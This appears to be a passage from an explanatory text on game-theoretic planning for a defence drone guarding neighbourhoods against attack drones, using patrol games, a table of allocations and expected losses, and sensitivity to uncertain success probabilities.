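Suppose a defence drone in the right neighbourhood detects an attack drone with probability 0.9, identifies it correctly with probability 0.9, reaches it in time with probability 0.7 and stops it with probability 0.8. If each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded, the drone succeeds overall with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.45. It therefore fails more than half the time, even though each step succeeds with probability at least 0.7.

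Atkinson and colleagues solved this kind of game for a smuggler who picks a route and a patrol that picks one to watch. Route *i* is worth *r*ᵢ to the smuggler, and a patrol there catches him with probability *c*ᵢ. If the patrol watches the route with probability *q*ᵢ, his expected gain is *r*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ*q*ᵢ). As in the earlier examples, the patrol keeps this gain equal across the most valuable routes and ignores any route worth less than that gain.

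The rule applies to the city with one drone and three neighbourhoods worth 12, 8 and 4, where failed attacks do no damage. If the drone's success chance, *c*, is the same everywhere and above one third, the drone still spends 0.4 + 0.2/*c* of its time in the richest neighbourhood, and the expected loss is 9.6 − 4.8*c*. The table also includes two cases in which *c* differs in one neighbourhood, perhaps because the city has installed better sensors there.

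| Chance that a drone on the spot succeeds | Time in the neighbourhoods worth 12, 8 and 4 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 4.80 |
| 0.8 everywhere | 0.65, 0.35, 0 | 5.76 |
| 0.45 everywhere | 0.84, 0.16, 0 | 7.42 |
| 0.9 in the second, 0.45 elsewhere | 0.89, 0.11, 0 | 7.18 |
| 0.9 in the richest, 0.45 elsewhere | 0.53, 0.47, 0 | 6.29 |
| One third everywhere | 1, 0, 0 | 8.00 |
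| 0.2 everywhere | 1, 0, 0 | 9.60 |

If the city assumed that interception was certain but the true chance of success were 0.45, it would lose 8.73, again more than if it left the drone in the richest neighbourhood every day.

Giving one neighbourhood better equipment reduces the time the drone spends there. When the drone succeeds nine times in ten in the second neighbourhood, a smaller presence there deters the attacker, so the drone spends more time in the richest. Atkinson and colleagues found the same effect in an example with four equally valuable routes, where the patrol spends 48 per cent of its time on the route where it is least effective and 12 per cent on the one where it is most effective.

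For the same increase in probability, improving the weakest step reduces the loss most. Raising the chance of reaching the attack drone from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the loss from 7.42 to 7.11, while raising the chance of detection from 0.9 to 1 cuts it only to 7.18. This comparison ignores cost, and the final improvement to perfect detection may be the most expensive.

The four probabilities are rough guesses, so the planner may plan for the wrong figure. If she plans for 0.45 and the true figure is 0.55, the city loses 0.34 more than it would under the best plan. If the true figure is 0.35, it loses 0.55 more. An unsure planner should therefore lean towards the lower estimate, which keeps the drone closer to the richest neighbourhood.

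### Which errors change the plan

When the drone's chance of success is the same everywhere, changing it does not always change the allocation. If the three neighbourhoods were equally valuable, the drone would spend a third of its time in each whatever the chance, and only the expected loss would change. The same applies to Hong's identical threats. In the unequal city, the drone stays in the richest neighbourhood once the chance falls below one third, so a further fall changes only the expected loss.

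That threshold depends on the number of attackers. If two attack drones strike different neighbourhoods, the defence drone should always guard the richest one when its chance of success is two thirds or less. At a chance of 0.45, the city loses about 14.6 on average. Above two thirds, always guarding the richest neighbourhood would make it a less attractive target than the third, so the defence drone should spend some of its time in the second.

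If false alarms are equally common everywhere, they have the same effect as a lower chance of success. A drone that spends 22 per cent of the day responding to harmless flights has about a 0.35 chance of success instead of 0.45. The best plan then keeps it in the richest neighbourhood 97 per cent of the time, and the loss rises to 7.90. If harmless flights are concentrated in one neighbourhood, as may happen around a tourist site, the chance of success differs between neighbourhoods and the allocation has to account for this.

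Losing track of an attacker can change where a drone should wait. In the earlier example with a junction, a defence drone waiting between two pairs of sites saves the second site of the attacked pair, but only if it learns of the first strike at once. If the report arrives in time with probability *t*, the city's average loss is 2 − *t*. A drone that ignores reports and sits on one of the four sites at random gives an average loss of 1.25, so the junction is better only if *t* is above three quarters. S2D2 sets *t* to 1, so it would choose the junction, if its neighbourhoods allowed that, even in a city where only half the reports arrived in time.
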